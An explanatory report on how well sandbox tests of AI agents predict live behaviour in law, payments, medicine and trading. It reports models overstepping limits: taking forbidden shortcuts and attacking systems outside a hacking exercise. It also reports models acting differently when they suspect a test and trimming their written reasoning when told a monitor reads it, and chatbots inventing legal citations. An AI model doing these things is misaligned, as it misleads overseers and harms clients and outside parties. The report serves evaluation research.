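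Some of these lawyers did have a review process. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York found in the *Flycatcher* case that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After the court demanded an explanation, he filed two more papers containing false citations. The judge entered judgment against his client and in October ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The judge held that the lawyer would have broken the rules just by submitting cases he hadn't read.

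In a Louisiana case reported in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft, and the lawyer asked Claude, an AI chatbot, to correct them. He then filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented and fined him $1,000 in May 2026. The clerk's review covered only the earlier draft, just as approval of a payment doesn't cover later edits to it.

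Adding reviewers doesn't help if each assumes someone else is checking. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case from December 2025 in which a partner used ChatGPT to draft text, knowing other partners would review it. The lead lawyer didn't think his final review included checking the cited cases. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the individual lawyer $10,000.

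Newer models still make citation errors, so their work still needs checking. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models released up to late 2025. The best model, from mid-2024, produced nonexistent or mismatched citations 1.23% of the time, compared with 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. Even at 1.23%, a brief with 60 citations would have about a 52% chance of containing at least one such error, if the errors were independent.

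### Supervision and confidentiality

In 2024, the American Bar Association explained in Formal Opinion 512 how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and must check its output as thoroughly as the tool and task require. Managers must set clear policies on the use of generative AI. Lawyers may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the tool, so a sandbox test or silent trial can affect how much review a lawyer must do.

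Williams argues that lawyers rarely have adequate evidence of this kind. For example, a firm that has tested its agent on short contracts has learned little about how the agent handles long briefs. Policies can't substitute for this evidence either. At one firm Williams cites, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently.

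Later rules are more specific about citations. New York's courts adopted a model rule, effective June 2026, that individual judges can choose to apply. It requires anyone who files AI-assisted papers to review them carefully and independently ensure that they contain no fabricated cases or statutes, and the filer's signature certifies that they did so. A Florida rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, these rules require review but don't set a minimum share of errors that it must catch.

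In England and Wales, the High Court ruled in *Ayinde* (June 2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It also called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure they do. Law Gazette (2026) reports that Charlotin's list included 59 UK cases by 9 June 2026, and names the large firm Pinsent Masons as the latest in a series of firms to put material invented by AI before a court.

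Under Opinion 512's confidentiality guidance, lawyers also need a client's informed consent before they enter information about the case into a tool that learns from users' input. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. Lawyers also have to consider whether an opponent could demand to see what they typed. Williams reports that at least one New York court has conditionally protected a litigant's AI prompts as trial preparation.

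### Agents on simulated matters

These duties make it awkward to copy real client files into a sandbox, especially one run by a vendor, so developers can use fictional clients instead. The simulated law firm described in *Recursa* (2026) has 46 clients, 266 matters and 9,288 files that an agent must search to answer questions. The simulated firm is part of the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms.

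In the benchmark's other tasks, an agent receives an instruction and a client's documents and must produce work for a lawyer to review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey’s Legal Agent Benchmark*). For example, it might have to report which of a company's contracts restrict a sale of the company. An agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion.

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best agent passed 7.1% of tasks in May 2026. The best score was 14.2% in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), and 27.08% on 19 November in Vals AI's version of the benchmark. Agents have probably improved, but the three runs used different software and graders, so the scores don't show by how much.

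The November leader, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual criteria. At that rate, a piece of work with 50 criteria would fail about two of them. This makes review difficult, because the draft looks good overall and the lawyer doesn't know where the faults are.

Agents did better on the legal research questions. The best agent in Drozdov and colleagues' study got 42.9% of them completely right, and the top score on the live leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), was 55.77% on 5 November.

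Human lawyers make mistakes too. LawSites' *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) covers a study in which lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the best AI tool.

Having agents check their own work seems to help a little. On Harvey's benchmark, agents that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average. That is sizeable given that the best score is 7.1%, but part of the difference may be because better models check their work more often.

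These tests mostly evaluate only the documents that agents produce. In Vals AI's version of Harvey's benchmark, agents have no internet access, so they never file or send anything. *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses a benchmark that goes somewhat further by simulating clients and court hearings in which the agent must follow the proper procedure.

### How well do lawyers catch errors?

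There appears to be no controlled study of how often practising lawyers catch errors in AI drafts. Williams says that studies of legal AI in general measure how often the tools fail, but not how likely someone is to notice.

In the closest study, Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review requests for default judgment with or without their tool. Students who had the tool were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The comparison may slightly overstate the tool's benefit, because students had 10 minutes per case and the website marked any unfinished requirements as satisfied. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from students working faster. The main result also doesn't show how often students rejected the tool's wrong recommendations, which is where automation bias would appear.

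Still, the tool doesn't have to be perfect to improve on current practice. The researchers audited 100 default judgments that a California court had granted and found errors in 37 that the claimants should have corrected first. The court should have refused another four outright.

### Pilots and their contracts

Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services in 2020, separate from the state's prescription pilot, to let providers serve real clients in ways that the usual rules on legal practice would forbid. Reported complaints of harm have been few relative to the number of services delivered. This is mildly reassuring, but clients can complain only about mistakes they notice, and someone whose provider missed a good argument may never find out. The sandbox also predates today's agents, so its overall record provides little evidence about them.

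A law firm can gather more direct evidence in its own pilot. Guidance on pilot contracts, which Mondaq published in October 2026, suggests that measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch may be as important as measuring the agent's error rate. A firm could measure that share by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many its lawyers find.

The guidance recommends that the contract list the data, tools and credentials the agent may use, and the actions it may take. For instance, a purchasing agent might be allowed to draft orders below a set value but not send them. The contract should also set minimum scores and specify which failures call for a retest and which stop the pilot. Tests should cover ambiguous instructions, broken tools and attempts to exceed the agent's authority.

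Under the guidance, a pilot should not turn into full deployment automatically. Utah's prescription pilot, by contrast, ends routine review after a fixed number of renewals. A law firm that followed the guidance would decide in advance whether any evidence would justify letting the agent file without a lawyer's review and, if so, what evidence.

Vendors may not offer such terms unless customers ask. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that vendors' off-the-shelf contracts for AI agents typically guarantee only that the service will be available. A vendor could meet that guarantee even if its agent often made mistakes.

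## Where does a sandbox differ from the live system?

An agent that does well with invented patients, dummy banks or fictional clients may still fail with real ones. A sandbox usually has cleaner records and easier customers than the live system, and its markets and other outside parties don't react to what the agent does. Tests also tend to end before slow effects appear. Researchers have measured some of these differences, mostly in customer-service experiments, trading and artificial medical records. Direct measurements for agents that pay invoices or file court documents are much harder to find.

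### Records that are too clean

Real records are messy because many people write them over many years. A hospital may have two files for one patient, with a penicillin allergy in only one of them. An accounts department may have entered a supplier twice, with different bank details. A program that generates sandbox records from rules typically creates each patient or supplier once and fills in every field, so the agent never has to decide which of two contradictory entries to trust.

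*The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.2 million artificial Massachusetts residents produced by Synthea, a leading generator. None of them had complications after a hip or knee replacement, compared with 2.9% of real patients in the state. An agent that monitors recovery from these operations would therefore have no complications to detect if it were tested on this data. On blood pressure control, the artificial patients did worse than real ones. None of those with high blood pressure had it under control, compared with about three-quarters of real patients.

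The size of some gaps depends on how the measures are defined. Among artificial patients admitted with a flare-up of chronic lung disease, 0.7% died within 30 days, compared with 7% of real patients, but a broader definition of the admissions raised the artificial figure to 5.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the problems largely to Synthea's reliance on clinical guidelines, which describe how care should go. Synthea didn't model doctors departing from the guidelines or how that affects patients. Later versions of Synthea may be better.

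Other generators learn patterns from real records. *Synthetic data in health care*, a review, describes a comparison in which analyses of such synthetic data gave results close to those from real data on five medical topics. That is reassuring for research on averages, but agents often fail on unusual cases. According to *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), an earlier evaluation found that the best generators recovered only about 40% of rare values. In finance, *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) warns that one method may fail to produce borrowers with extremely low credit scores, though it describes another designed to include them. A lending agent tested without such borrowers could look safer than it is.

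Each column of data can also look right while the combinations are wrong. A set of artificial records might have the correct numbers of old people and of people with kidney failure but pair them at random, so that a 25-year-old is as likely to have kidney failure as an 85-year-old. Lin (2025), in *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, found that language models produced reliable health records with a few features but lost realistic correlations as the number of features grew. A buyer may not notice this fault, because data with independently shuffled columns passes one common test of realism, according to a finding cited in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*.

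### Replies that are too tidy

A simulated bank gives only the replies that someone programmed. A real bank may take 40 seconds to answer, return an error code that isn't in the manual, or accept a payment and then report that it failed. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists delays and changing interfaces among the things artificial environments often model poorly.

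Even careful imitations need a lot of correction. *ClawsBench* (2026) built mock versions of five office services, including Gmail and Slack, and compared their replies with recordings from real accounts. It found and fixed 11 recurring types of bug and documented 65 quirks in how the real services behave. These were popular services that the researchers could query freely. A firm imitating a bank or a court filing system would probably have fewer recordings to check against, and it can't easily record a rare failure before it happens.

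Isolation causes part of this problem, because when a sandbox blocks the network, programs receive either an error or a fixed reply. In Wu and colleagues' system, the report that the approver reads labels fixed replies as simulated. A payment preview could do the same, so that a clerk doesn't mistake "accepted" from a dummy bank for a reply from the real one.

### People who are too easy to help

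Many agents must get information from a person, such as a patient describing symptoms or a supplier asking about a late payment. Developers often have a language model play that person because it is cheap and always available. Two studies in 2026 replaced the model with people on τ-bench, a set of invented customer-service tasks for airlines and shops.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks and were compared with 31 simulators. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and its best rate was 77.8%. At face value, those two figures mean that a company expecting to fail 222 of every 1,000 customers would fail 364.

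The simulated customers volunteered too much. A simulator might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, when a person would just ask for help with a return. They were also wordier and more polite. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Agents therefore got less practice at asking for missing details and dealing with annoyed customers. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but it resembled those people less overall.

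The scoring was unrealistic too. τ-bench automatically checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that this check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some of these people may have been wrong, since they couldn't see the database. But an agent can also update the database correctly and still leave the customer unsure whether the refund is coming.

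Tests with simulated customers can underestimate an agent's success rate as well as overestimate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six success rates that an agent had achieved with simulated customers. The simulated rates averaged 50% by design, and the agent's average with people in the United States was close to that, at 45.2%. The differences were larger within some groups of tasks. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people, while on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time.

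Part of that last result may be a statistical effect. Each task's simulated success rate came from only five runs, and an agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8^5). Such a task would look impossible in simulation, and its measured success rate would then rise whoever the agent worked with.

The gap also varied with the customer's dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator predicted the second group's results much less accurately. Seshadri and colleagues also found that changing the model that played the customer could shift the agent's success rate by about 9 percentage points. Participants in both studies acted out a script. Real customers have their own money at stake, so they may differ from simulators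 even more.

Simulated patients have a similar problem. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) notes that real patients often describe their symptoms vaguely and leave out important details unless asked, so its simulator includes vagueness as a trait. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated patients also vary less than real ones. The study had 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients with a stated severity of illness, then compared them with real people who had the same total score. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a depression questionnaire, real people with fairly high scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, because someone might, for example, sleep badly but eat normally. The models gave that answer at most 4.5% of the time.

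This probably happened because the models knew only the condition and its severity, so they gave every symptom a typical level. If all simulated patients have nearly every symptom, an agent could do well by ticking every box, so a test can't show whether it would notice that a symptom is absent.

Developers sometimes check a simulator by swapping in another one. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) tested models that refer patients to hospital departments, and their accuracy followed much the same pattern whichever of two models played the patient. This is evidence that the result didn't depend on one simulator. But both simulators could be unrealistic in the same way, and the study's comparison with people used only three physicians acting as patients.

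### Markets that don't react

Simulated trades usually ignore the effect of the agent's own order on the price. Suppose an agent wants 2,000 shares, and sellers are offering 500 at 14 pounds, 500 at 14.05 and 1,000 at 14.10. A simple simulator fills the whole order at 14 pounds, for 28,000 pounds. On a real exchange, the order uses up the cheapest shares first and costs 28,125 pounds. If the agent made one such trade on each of 250 working days, it would pay about 31,000 pounds more than the simulation showed. Another trader might also buy the cheapest shares before the agent does, or the price might move while the agent is still generating its order.

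Many tests of trading agents leave these effects out. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) notes that many studies assume, without discussion, that every order is filled completely at the last observed price. Some simulators charge a commission but, as *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out, still omit the gap between buying and selling prices, the order's effect on the market, failed orders and delays. These costs affect some strategies more than others, so a simulation can also rank the wrong strategy first.

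In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran each of four AI trading methods in three ways over the same four weeks in August and September 2026. They simulated trades from recorded prices, placed pretend orders in a cryptocurrency exchange's own test environment, and traded with real money. Three of the methods were conventional prediction models, and the fourth, Qwen, was a language model.

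| Method | Simulated from recorded prices | Exchange's test environment | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
| TRA | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |
| XGBoost | −3.60% | 0.34% | −0.79% |
| Qwen | 6.18% | 10.10% | 3.72% |

Three of the four methods did worse with real money than in the exchange's test environment, and Qwen's return fell by 6.38 percentage points. The average difference between the intended price and the actual price was nearly six times larger in live trading. Delays grew only from about 39 to 47 seconds, so they probably weren't the main cause.

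This is the most direct comparison of simulated and live trading here, but it covers only four methods in one month. Qwen may also have made different decisions in the test and live runs, because language models can answer the same prompt differently. Over a longer period, Yu and colleagues compared 14 methods in the simulation from recorded prices and in the exchange's test environment, and 10 did better in the test environment. A simulation can therefore overstate or understate performance, so a firm can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed percentage from the result.

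*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) discloses how the company's simulator favoured its agents. The simulator filled orders at the current price, with no slippage (worsening of the price between decision and trade), and left out the periodic payments that holders of these contracts make or receive. The agents often traded with leverage, and a real exchange closes a leveraged position when losses use up too much of the trader's deposit. The simulator did this roughly twice as late as the exchange would have, which gave losing trades extra time to recover. Even so, the agents, most of them trading with pretend money, lost about $217,000 overall.

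*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports a larger gap. Its five-year historical test returned about seven times as much with ideal execution as with realistic execution, but the realistic version also used a more cautious trading policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of execution.

Outside trading, people react to an agent's actions less often, but their reactions can matter more. A supplier who is paid twice may not report it. An opposing lawyer will look for weaknesses in whatever the agent files. Fraudsters who learn that an agent reads a company's invoices can write invoices to fool it.

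### Effects that appear later

Some data change in the minutes between a preview and its commit, and some consequences of an agent's actions take weeks or months to appear. A supplier may complain about a missing payment after 30 days, and an auditor may find a duplicate payment at the end of the year. One measure that Chen and colleagues used counts heart attacks within 7 days of a joint replacement, deaths within 30 days and infected joints within 90. A one-month test of an agent that manages patients after surgery would miss many of those infections, however realistic the simulated patients were.

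Testers can speed up the clock in an artificial system. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents that monitor websites, uses artificial sites so that its designers can pause, schedule and exactly replay events, which they couldn't do on a live platform. Testers could simulate 90 days of recovery in an afternoon, but the agent would encounter only the complications that someone had thought to schedule.

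Many tests don't simulate the passage of time. *SynthCorp* (2026) criticises tests for data-handling agents that use a single snapshot, because a snapshot holds no record of how the data changed. An agent tested on a snapshot can't notice that a supplier's bank details are new.

Market conditions also change after the test. In Yu and colleagues' study, the eight prediction models that advanced to the exchange's test environment had all made money in a simulation of 2025, but only two made money in the test environment in the summer of 2026. The same two were the only ones to make money in a simulation of that summer based on recorded prices. So the change in the market, rather than the method of simulating trades, explains most of the reversal. Picking the best models from a larger group may also have contributed, since some had probably been lucky in 2025.

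### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent completes 300 test payments without a mistake. If its true failure rate were 1% or higher, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%.

For other numbers of runs, the upper bound on the failure rate p is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of independent runs without a failure. It comes from setting the chance of no failures in n runs, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for p. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3.

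A bound of 1% from 300 clean runs still allows 100 failures in 10,000 live payments, though the real number could be far lower, or zero. The firm would need 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one failure in 10,000. In Utah's prescription pilot, even 250 perfect renewals in a class of drug would still allow a failure rate of 1.2%. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If the developers then change the agent to fix the fault, they should start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

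The calculation holds only if the test cases are like a random sample of live ones. Suppose 4% of a firm's real invoices have changed bank details and the agent gets every one of them wrong. If the test set contains no such invoices, the agent can pass all 300 tests and then make 400 mistakes in 10,000 live payments, four times the calculated maximum. A random sample of 300 real invoices would probably include about 12 with changed details, so the firm would almost certainly discover the problem.

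The runs also have to be independent. Repeating 30 invoices ten times each gives 300 runs, but if the agent treats an invoice the same way every time, the firm has tested only 30 cases and the bound is about 10%. The calculation also fails if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Invented cases can still help if the firm counts them separately. If the agent handles all 300 invented invoices with changed bank details correctly, its failure rate on that type is probably below 1%. If such invoices make up 4% of real invoices, they should cause at most about 4 failures in 10,000 payments. This limit is much lower than 300 ordinary invoices could establish, but it assumes that the invented invoices are as hard to judge as real ones.

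Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that testers can't list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail, since developers build agents to be flexible. They conclude that people have to supervise agents while they work. They are right that testers can't make such a list, but testing on a random sample of live cases doesn't require one, because unforeseen problems turn up in the sample about as often as in real use. However, even a large random sample can miss rare but serious failures.

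### What narrows the gaps, and at what cost

Making a sandbox more realistic usually means adding something real, such as patients' records or a connection to another company, so a failure of isolation can do more harm. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had affected real outside systems.

Replaying real cases brings back the duplicates, gaps and contradictions. Even a little real data can help. *The Average Patient* restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation by giving models real symptom profiles to put into words. But replay reduces privacy, because more employees, and perhaps a vendor, can then see medical or legal files. Removing names offers limited protection, since the unusual cases that are most useful for testing are also the easiest to recognise. A town may have only one patient with a particular disease. Replay also can't show how people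 would have responded to something new, such as a question from the agent that nobody asked at the time.

For conversations, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. Actors are the safer choice for medical conversations. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) used them as its standard of comparison because privacy rules make recordings of real patients hard to get. But actors aren't ill, and they are expensive to recruit and train.

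A partner's test system, such as one run by the firm's bank, is usually a better imitation than anything the firm could build, because the partner knows its own software. In the trading study, returns in the exchange's test environment differed from live returns by an average of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the simulation from recorded prices. The improvement was much larger for the Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with their variability. Its average error fell by about half. But the partner sees whatever the firm sends, so the firm needs either artificial records or an agreement about data. The connection also creates another possible way out of the sandbox.

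Shadow mode misses some of the real reactions to an agent's actions, which appear only in live use. A firm can limit the risk of live use by capping what the agent can do. If it allows 300 payments of up to 200 pounds each, it can lose at most 60,000 pounds, and at a failure rate of 1% it would probably lose no more than about 600 pounds.

Caps on transaction size make a pilot less realistic. An order for 20 shares won't move the price as an order for 20,000 would, and a fraudster may not bother with a 200-pound invoice. A firm that raises its cap from 200 to 20,000 pounds after a pilot without problems is moving into cases it hasn't tested, so it should raise the cap in steps.

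Money caps don't work for drug orders, because one wrong dose can kill. A hospital could instead start with a short list of drugs that are unlikely to do serious harm and still require a doctor to sign every order. It would learn little, though, about how the agent handles dangerous drugs like potassium. Patients should also know that they are part of a trial. If harm could take 90 days to appear, the hospital has to follow patients for at least that long before it expands the list.

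## Do AI models behave differently when they recognise a test?

A clean test record is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in live use, but an agent that recognises a test may behave differently. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that someone is testing it rather than using it. For example, an invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" for exactly 1,000 pounds, in a ledger with no other payments, is a fairly strong sign of a test.

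When people say a model recognises a test, they can mean three things: it can tell a test from real use when asked, it mentions unprompted while working that it may be in a test, or it acts differently because it suspects a test. Only a change in behaviour makes a sandbox result wrong. An audit is still valid if a clerk spots the auditor's planted invoice but handles it like any other.

Suppose an agent recognises 60% of test cases as tests. It gets 1% of those wrong, but 5% of the cases it believes are real. The test would show an error rate of 2.6% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%). In live use, where the agent would rarely suspect a test, the rate would be nearly 5%.

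### Can models tell a test from real use?

The obvious way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it transcripts from tests and from real use and ask which are which. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work which found that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, could pick out tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and often identified exactly what they measured.

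Researchers can also look for the distinction inside the model by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models, and each probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. But this information may not affect the model's behaviour.

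### Counting remarks about testing

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can count how often it mentions a test. Early on, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this in perhaps 1–2% of cases, according to a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In a study that Apollo and OpenAI published in September 2025, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) used this increase to argue that the problem was growing quickly.

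Newer models make these remarks more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes Apollo's results. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% at the high setting for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Because Astra's awareness was high and Apollo had only three days with the model, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of awareness, according to a passage from its system card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

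The rate of test awareness depends heavily on the task, so a firm can't assume that a vendor's figure applies to its own sandbox. OpenAI also had Astra continue 54,218 real coding tasks from OpenAI staff, with another model simulating the tools' replies. Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of these, far below the rate in Apollo's tests. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done.

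Counting remarks misses anything the model doesn't write down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, and that in one test Astra shortened its reasoning disproportionately when told a monitor was reading it. Outside testers often can't see the reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) had to limit its count to models whose reasoning could be read consistently. A law firm that rents an agent may see only a summary of the agent's reasoning, or none of it.

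Anthropic therefore also looks at the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge model gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of being tested appears connected to a concrete choice. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6 or more in 36% of transcripts and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43%, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. This measure is closer to what a buyer needs, but cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or by how much. An agent that checks a bank account twice because it suspects a test could get the same score as one that skips the check for the same reason.

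### Changing what the model believes

A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes whether the model believes it is being tested, most simply by adding a sentence to the instructions. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on a task that offers a forbidden shortcut. When an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well.

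Researchers can avoid that problem by altering the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by weakening an internal signal that distinguishes testing from ordinary conversation. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately and remarks about testing fell, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model alone probably doesn't explain the result. Hobbhahn likewise reported that covert misbehaviour increased when awareness of being tested was removed and decreased when it was added.

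In those experiments, models behaved better when they suspected a test. OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). The study compared how six models responded to obstacles, such as warnings and restrictions, in a test and in similar situations from records of real coding work. An agent succeeded if it respected the warning or restriction instead of looking for a way around it. All six models did worse in the test.

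The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain it. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting instructions planted by an attacker. That makes some sense, because a model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it.

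Those figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The comparison with real use is weaker evidence than this experiment, because the researchers could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

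A sandbox can therefore make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the model and on what the test appears to measure. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability than when it treated them as a test of its limits. A sandbox full of invoices to process probably looks like a test of ability, so an agent may make a payment there that it would query in real work.

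The warnings test can still help a firm choose between agents, even though its scores were too low. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

### How much do these results prove?

A remark about testing doesn't show that the model behaved differently because of it. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra also mentioned testing more often, but these remarks don't seem to explain its better record, because it still had about 57% fewer flags in the cases where neither model's reasoning showed any sign of test awareness. Awareness that Astra didn't write down could still explain the difference.

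Another of OpenAI's results is harder to interpret. The company gave both models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a honeypot, an easier target that was off limits. Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* replies that the set-up was contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half the runs. OpenAI answers that most of this reasoning seemed to be about whether the task was deliberately impossible. The written reasoning can't settle the dispute, but an experiment that varied Astra's belief about the honeypot might.

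Some people would also say that noticing a bad test is simply competence, and they have a point. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. An agent that becomes suspicious of an implausible request is using a skill it will need to catch a forged invoice, and developers shouldn't train that out of it. But a test built on an implausible request still doesn't show the firm what the agent would do with a plausible one.

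For ordinary business use, the most important objection is that recognising a test may not affect honest mistakes. If a hospital's agent reads a potassium level of 3.2 as 2.3, it doesn't know it has made a mistake, so recognising a test won't correct it. Most of the evidence so far concerns choices, such as whether to take a shortcut or obey a warning. Test awareness seems likely to have less effect on misread numbers than on whether the agent checks the patient's kidney results, admits that a lab result is missing or stops to ask a doctor. But those choices can also lead to a wrong dose, and extra care in a test could catch some misreadings.

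That expectation is a guess, because none of the experiments above measured evaluation awareness in agents that pay suppliers, order drugs or file court documents. OpenAI's warnings test comes closest because it covers several kinds of professional work, but the real-use records it was compared with came from coding.

### When a model takes a live system for a test

The opposite mistake could do more damage, because an agent that thinks a real payment is simulated may take less care with it. OpenAI acknowledges that careless behaviour may come from models wrongly believing they are in a "toy environment".

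Hsu and Arnesen studied real coding situations with a warning or some other obstacle, which may look like a trap. In 4.6% to 23.5% of these cases, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were in an evaluation, according to Infobae. In the broader sample of coding work at OpenAI, the rate was 0.76%. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 live payments would suspect a test in about 76 of them.

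It is less clear how often such a belief leads to harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises that appeared to give it internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and its judgement was sometimes correct. Real companies would be at less risk if Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of bounds.

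Live business data contain many details that look fake. Real suppliers send invoices for exactly 1,000 pounds, and a hospital may keep a dummy patient in its live system for training staff. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic advises it to behave as if the consequences may be real, even when it suspects a test. A firm can give its agent the same instruction, but shouldn't rely on it. Payment caps and approval gates are more dependable because they work whether or not the agent believes it is being tested.

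### Removing the cues from a business sandbox

Typical sandboxes for payment agents contain many cues that suggest a test. Names like "Jane Doe" and "Acme", round amounts and consecutive invoice numbers are easy to replace. Test credentials are harder to replace, because many contain the word "test" so that staff don't confuse them with live ones. The firm could keep this label visible to staff but hide it from the agent by having other software attach the credentials to each request.

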